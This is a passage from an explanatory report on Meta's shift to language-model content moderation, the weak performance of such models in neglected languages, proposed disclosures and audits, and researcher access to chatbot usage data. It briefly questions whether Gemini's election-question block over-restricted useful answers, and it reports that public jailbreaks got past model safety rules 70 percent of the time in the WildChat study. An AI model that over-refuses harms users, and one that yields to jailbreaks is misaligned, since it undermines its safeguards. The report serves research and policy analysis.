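Meta has gone furthest in testing Willner's idea on real users. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years to find serious violations such as scams. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools Meta was testing used large language models and that the company would rely less on outside firms that supply human moderators. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that language models had replaced about half of human moderation requests in 2025. Meta planned to raise the share above 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

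The change was expected to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta says its reason is quality. It says the new models understand satire and changing language better than older classifiers and cover more languages. In a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said its latest tests showed the systems making 13 percent fewer enforcement mistakes than humans on average, while finding 10 percent more actual violations.

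If the tests were sound, the result is important, because moving a threshold could not have produced both improvements. The statement omits how many mistakes the human reviewers made, who they were, and how the results varied by language. Who they were matters because it is much easier to outperform a reviewer who relies on Google Translate than one who grew up with the dialect.

An average can also improve while some users are treated worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform checks 100,000 posts, 95 percent of them in English, and replaces its reviewers with a model:

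| Language | Posts | Reviewers' errors | Model's errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95,000 | 4,750 (5%) | 3,800 (4%) | 20% fewer |
| Another language | 5,000 | 400 (8%) | 600 (12%) | 50% more |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,150 (5.15%) | 4,400 (4.4%) | 15% fewer |

The platform could truthfully announce 15 percent fewer mistakes, even though speakers of the second language now face 50 percent more. An average error rate that gave both languages equal weight would rise from 6.5 percent to 8 percent. There is no evidence that this has happened at Meta, but a single average can't rule it out.

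If Meta's 13 percent figure refers to mistakes per decision, its systems will still make more mistakes in total than the reviewers did once they make about 15 percent more decisions.

### What Meta's employees say

Several unnamed Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a much worse account in November 2026. They said that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). One said that Meta was cutting both lower-paid contractors, such as those in Kenya, and full-time staff who handle more complex cases. Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. An employee who tried to raise problems with particular teams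 found several times that the whole team was gone.

The employees describe what one would expect if Nicholas is right, and they can see the system at work. But employees hear about failures more often than about correct decisions, and these employees had watched colleagues lose their jobs and gave no error rates. Their account and Meta's could both be true if the new systems do well on common cases in English and badly on unusual ones in other languages.

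Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 210 takedown incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. These counts don't settle whether newer language models have changed moderation, because the increase may partly reflect more people knowing to report to the group, and nobody has established how many of the incidents involved AI. The group also reported that Instagram had restricted or suspended accounts supporting President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva during Brazil's election runoff. Meta said that most Brazilian takedowns followed court orders or electoral regulations.

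In its reply, Meta did mention one measure aimed directly at the problem with Arabic. After a human rights review, it began work in 2022 on recommendations that included a system to detect an Arabic post's dialect and send the post to the moderators most likely to understand it. This would have helped the reviewers in the leaked documents, who were working across dialects they didn't know, but the system depends on Meta continuing to employ people who speak those dialects.

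## What does he want companies, researchers and governments to do, and what has been done?

In *Lost in Translation*, Nicholas and Bhatia recommended that anyone who appeals an automated decision should reach a person fluent in the language of the post. Sending a post to someone who knows its dialect is close to that. They also made other recommendations for companies, researchers, funders and governments.

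### Disclosure and narrow tasks

Nicholas and Bhatia wanted companies to disclose where they use language models, which languages they use them in, and which languages the models were trained on. Researchers would then know where to look for mistakes. At the time, companies advertised their systems in blog posts and released research versions of their models, which differed from the ones they used on real posts. Many wouldn't say which languages their systems covered. Publishing this information would cost little money, though it could also show abusive users where a platform's moderation is weak.

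The number of languages a model covers doesn't show how well it works in each one. Meta had trained a model on more than 200 languages, and Google responded with a plan for 1,000, but Nicholas and Bhatia found it unclear what either company meant by a model "working" in a language. Meta was still advertising coverage in March 2026, when it said its new AI systems could work in 98 percent of the languages people speak online, according to Aswad, Carozza and colleagues in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*.

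They also asked companies to use these systems only within "narrow remits", without saying how narrow. This could reasonably mean that a platform should let a model enforce only the rules it has been tested on, in the languages it has been tested in. The testing would offset some of the savings that make language models attractive. A platform that moderates ten kinds of harm in fifty languages could replace five hundred classifiers with one model, but it would still have to test that model on every combination of harm and language.

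### What human reviewers can and can't do

Human reviewers make poor decisions too. In a 2024 case about a speech in Pakistan's parliament, two of Meta's reviewers reached opposite conclusions about the same video. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), Wisniak (2025) describes human review as costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. EFF says the main benefit of automation is that it spares badly paid moderators from seeing horrific posts.

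The time human review takes depends on which posts people review. In the earlier invented example, users wrote 10 million posts and a classifier flagged 109,400 of them. At a thousand decisions a day, one moderator would need 10,000 working days to read every post, but about 109 to read the flagged ones. If the platform removed the flagged posts automatically and users appealed a tenth of the removals, reviewing the appeals would take about 11 days. But reviewing only appeals doesn't help people who don't appeal, and a post about a protest may be useless by the time a reviewer restores it.

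Wisniak replies that a company worried about harm to its moderators could hire more of them, pay them better and involve them in designing the tools. Language models could sort the simpler cases or offer a second opinion, and people would make the final decisions. Each person would then see fewer posts, though the remaining ones could be just as disturbing. EFF also wants software to assist moderators rather than replace them, and people to decide appeals. Meta, by contrast, is giving language models much of its reviewers' work.

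Nicholas and Bhatia asked that the people who review appeals know the language. Human appeals help most when reviewers are fluent, because they can catch mistakes that the model would repeat.

### What governments should leave alone

Nicholas and Bhatia told governments not to require automated moderation, even indirectly. A law that fined platforms for failing to remove illegal posts within an hour would leave them no time for human review. Unless the law also punished wrongful removals, platforms would have a strong incentive to set a low threshold for removing posts. The software might then remove a journalist's report about a politician's use of a slur along with the slur itself. Governments could also use such systems to suppress dissent.

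Governments that follow this advice would lose a quick way to act against a platform that neglects incitement. Nicholas and Bhatia point out in their September 2023 commentary that harmful posts left online have fuelled violence and even genocide. They still want governments to press companies to improve their systems, clarify their rules and treat languages more equally. But they concede that public pressure and the law can do only so much to make companies invest in smaller languages.

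EFF and Wisniak also oppose laws that would force platforms to automate moderation. But Wisniak wants the law to require human oversight, appeals, and disclosure of the systems' accuracy. In the United States, some of those requirements could face the same First Amendment objections as Florida's law.

Nicholas and Bhatia were also wary of waiting for perfect systems. If companies used language models only in English until they had enough data in other languages, speakers of those languages would fall further behind. They called both using the models too early and waiting too long "lose-lose".

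### Who should pay for better data

To prevent mistakes rather than correct them on appeal, companies need better training text and tests in neglected languages. Nicholas and Bhatia wanted local speakers to help build and assess the systems. Their example was Uli, a project by two Indian nonprofits, Tattle and the Centre for Internet & Society. Experts on subjects such as gender-based and communal violence labelled posts in Indian English, Tamil and Hindi for the project's tool, which detects abuse on Twitter.

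In the September 2023 commentary, they argue that companies underinvest in such work because of a free-rider problem. Once someone puts a good collection of Amharic text on the web, any company can train on it without taking anything away from the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the collection costs $1 million to make and is worth $300,000 to each of five platforms. It would be worth $1.5 million to them in total, but a platform that paid for it alone would lose $700,000 while its four rivals got the data free.

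This explains why companies don't pay for public data, but a company could also build a private collection, as large companies already train their products on proprietary text. The commentary's other explanation applies to private collections. Many of these languages are spoken mainly in poorer countries, so a company may not recover its costs even when a language has hundreds of millions of speakers. Sharing the cost wouldn't help if the data costs more than it is worth to all the companies combined. Someone who values it for other reasons would then have to pay, which supports Nicholas and Bhatia's appeal to governments and charitable foundations.

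Academics also have little incentive to work on languages other than English, because prestigious journals and conferences favour work on English. Between May 2022 and January 2023, the Association for Computational Linguistics published 5,290 papers. German was the language mentioned most often in the abstracts after English, with 27 papers. Another 4,720 abstracts named no language, which almost always means the paper is about English.

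LORELEI, a program that the American military research agency DARPA ran from 2015 to 2020, came closest to the investment they wanted. It was supposed to help humanitarian workers translate and extract information from languages with little digital text. It produced many good datasets, which still improve models' performance in those languages. But DARPA gave the program's $26 million to large American universities and defence contractors, and none directly to researchers from the communities that spoke the languages. DARPA also wanted systems that could adapt quickly to any new language from a small amount of text. Nicholas and Bhatia think this approach can work for basic translation, but that moderation requires a deeper knowledge of each language.

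They preferred the model of EVALITA, an event hosted by the Italian Association for Computational Linguistics. Researchers submit datasets for new tasks, such as identifying misogyny, and others compete to build the best system for each task. The organisers publish the results, which attracts more researchers to work on Italian. Google has used some of the datasets to evaluate and improve its Italian moderation, so at least one large company will use good tests that others make. But Italy is a rich country with established universities, and a similar event would be harder to start for Tigrinya.

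Nicholas and Bhatia want funding to go to existing research networks for such languages, such as Masakhane for African languages and AmericasNLP for Indigenous languages of the Americas. Wisniak reported in 2025 that smaller community-led models, including Masakhane's, performed comparably in tasks like translation and sentiment analysis. This is encouraging, but a model that translates a sentence correctly can still fail to detect a local insult.

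### Impact assessments and audits

Nicholas and Bhatia also asked companies to publish human rights impact assessments when they develop, test, deploy and evaluate a language model. Before using a model in a new language, a company would consider how the model's mistakes could affect the people who speak that language. They did not design an audit, in which an auditor, ideally an independent one, checks a system against a standard. They didn't say who would conduct it, how often, with what data, or how many mistakes would be too many.

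EFF wants companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, with particular attention to neglected languages, marginalised groups and conflict zones. It also wants them to audit outside vendors. Wisniak recommends that platforms negotiate performance standards and audit rights when they buy a model from another company.

An auditor could estimate the share of removals in one language that were mistakes, to within about five percentage points, by checking about 400 randomly chosen removed posts. Fifty languages would require 20,000 posts. A large platform could pay for this, but the auditor would need access to the posts and fluent speakers to judge them. Finding the violations that a system missed would take far more reading.

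The European Union now requires more auditing than Nicholas and Bhatia asked for. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess their risks every year, including risks to freedom of expression, and outside auditors must examine their safeguards. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the resulting documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Article 42 of the law also requires these platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. This is close to the disclosure Nicholas and Bhatia wanted, but it does not cover Arabic, Hindi or Swahili.

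The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to judge its moderation decisions, is also reviewing Meta's systems. In March 2026, Aswad and colleagues, who co-chair the Board, welcomed the possible benefits of Meta's new AI systems but called for regular audits. They also urged Meta to publish its test results so people could see how the systems perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

In October the Board opened a public consultation, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asked how companies should test and audit language models, how well the models moderate content in neglected languages, and when they should pass a decision to a person. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it can study things that most researchers can't see. It has not yet published its conclusions.

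Not everyone who responded to the consultation was mainly worried about wrongful removals. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, gave the example of an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice box emoji stood for Jews. A model that can't recognize the code would leave the video up, but one that treats every juice box emoji as suspicious would remove harmless posts. If an audit counted only one of these kinds of mistake, a company could improve its results by making more of the other.

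### From hidden posts to private chats

Nicholas first called for researcher access in 2022, asking for data on shadowbanned posts and users. CDT recommended sharing it "under certain conditions", so that researchers could check companies' claims about shadowbanning and look for undisclosed harms. Platforms would have to protect the restricted users' privacy and prevent the data from revealing how to evade detection.

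Social media data has since become harder to access in some ways. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* describes the disappearance of CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that let researchers and journalists follow public posts. Meta, Reddit and X have restricted other tools, and some researchers have been threatened with lawsuits for collecting public data.

In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), Nicholas extended his argument to AI companies. He wanted researchers to have access to usage data, mainly records of people's conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Researchers had identified many harms that chatbots could cause, but had little evidence of how often those harms happened. For example, Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections after a study found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about voting. People outside Google could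 not tell whether the change blocked more misinformation than useful information, because they did not know how many people asked Gemini about elections or what they asked.

Chats are harder to study than social media posts because they are private. When children began eating Tide Pods, which are laundry detergent capsules, researchers and journalists could see the trend on TikTok and warn people. If a chatbot recommended something equally dangerous, the only records might be the user's and the company's. Researchers also can't anonymise chats just by deleting usernames, because people type in their medical problems, private thoughts and employers' secrets.

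Even a complete chat may not show what the user was doing. Someone who asks for an email demanding payment of a debt could be running a scam, or trying to get money back from a friend without awkwardness.

### Three ways to share usage data

The first of three routes Nicholas proposed is donation, in which users choose to give researchers their chats. A company can build a tool for this or let users download their history, or researchers can write a browser extension that records what a volunteer sees. In the WildChat project, researchers gave users free access to paid OpenAI models, and users agreed to share their conversations in return. When users tried publicly available jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, the jailbreaks worked 70 percent of the time. Donation has the advantage of consent, but volunteers may differ from other users, and people with something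 to hide probably won't take part.

Companies can also block data donation. Facebook shut down New York University's Ad Observer, an extension that collected the political ads volunteers saw, and said its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required this. The FTC disagreed and rebuked Facebook for using privacy as a pretext. Nicholas therefore wanted lawmakers to protect researchers who collect data in good faith with users' permission, as well as the companies that let them do so.

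The second route is for AI companies to publish statistics about how people use their products, especially for medical, financial or election advice. These statistics reveal little about any individual, but the company decides what to count and may turn the report into marketing. To address this, Nicholas proposed that outside experts suggest the questions and that companies publish their methods.

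The third is direct access to a company's records. This avoids the biases of volunteers and of company reports, but most users won't have agreed to it. To protect them, Nicholas suggested that researchers could analyse the data in a monitored system without seeing the raw chats, or that the company could run the analysis for them. The company could also add random noise to hide individuals while preserving broader patterns, a method called differential privacy. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether these methods would protect chatbot users well enough, so he asked only for trials.

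AI companies also have commercial reasons not to share users' chats with researchers. Researchers might discover that a product works badly, and competitors could use its answers to train their own. Nicholas cites a team at the University of California, Berkeley, that trained a model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations for $300 and came close to matching OpenAI's technology. But users had already shared those conversations through another service, so keeping chats from researchers would not have prevented this.

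He replied that other industries share sensitive data safely. Drug companies give researchers clinical trial data, and utilities share records of electricity use. He would let AI companies vet researchers and set security rules, preferably with neutral third parties involved, but would not let them suppress embarrassing findings. The comparison with drug trials is imperfect, because trial patients know they are taking part in research, while someone asking a chatbot about a rash has not agreed to that. This makes donation the easiest of the three routes to defend.

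### What outsiders can see in 2026

When Nicholas wrote his report, Microsoft had published some research on its Copilot chatbot. One study found people relied on it more than on ordinary search for complex tasks and knowledge work. He wasn't sure such high-level findings would help policymakers. Anthropic's February 2026 study of AI agents, which he co-wrote, is a later example of a company analysing its own usage data.

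Such studies can use records that no outsider has. But readers can't tell from published totals whether the company sorted its data correctly or left out something important. To check, they would need the underlying records, or at least an independent researcher who could repeat the analysis.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. These risks include threats to fundamental rights, so a researcher could in principle ask for records of removed or demoted posts. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that the social scientist Katrin Weller considers Article 40 helpful but imperfect.

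The law never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take advantage of this by offering only anonymised totals and predefined datasets. A monthly count of removed Arabic posts would be one such total, but a researcher would have to read the posts to know how many were removed by mistake.

Enforcement has also taken time. The European Commission did not accept X's plan for meeting its transparency and researcher access duties until July 2026, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry it out.

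In 2024 Nicholas suggested that Article 40 might one day apply to chatbots if the EU classed them as search engines. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. This doesn't guarantee researchers access to ChatGPT conversations, because the designation alone doesn't settle whether the law treats them as private. If it does, Nicholas noted, Article 40 would not cover them.
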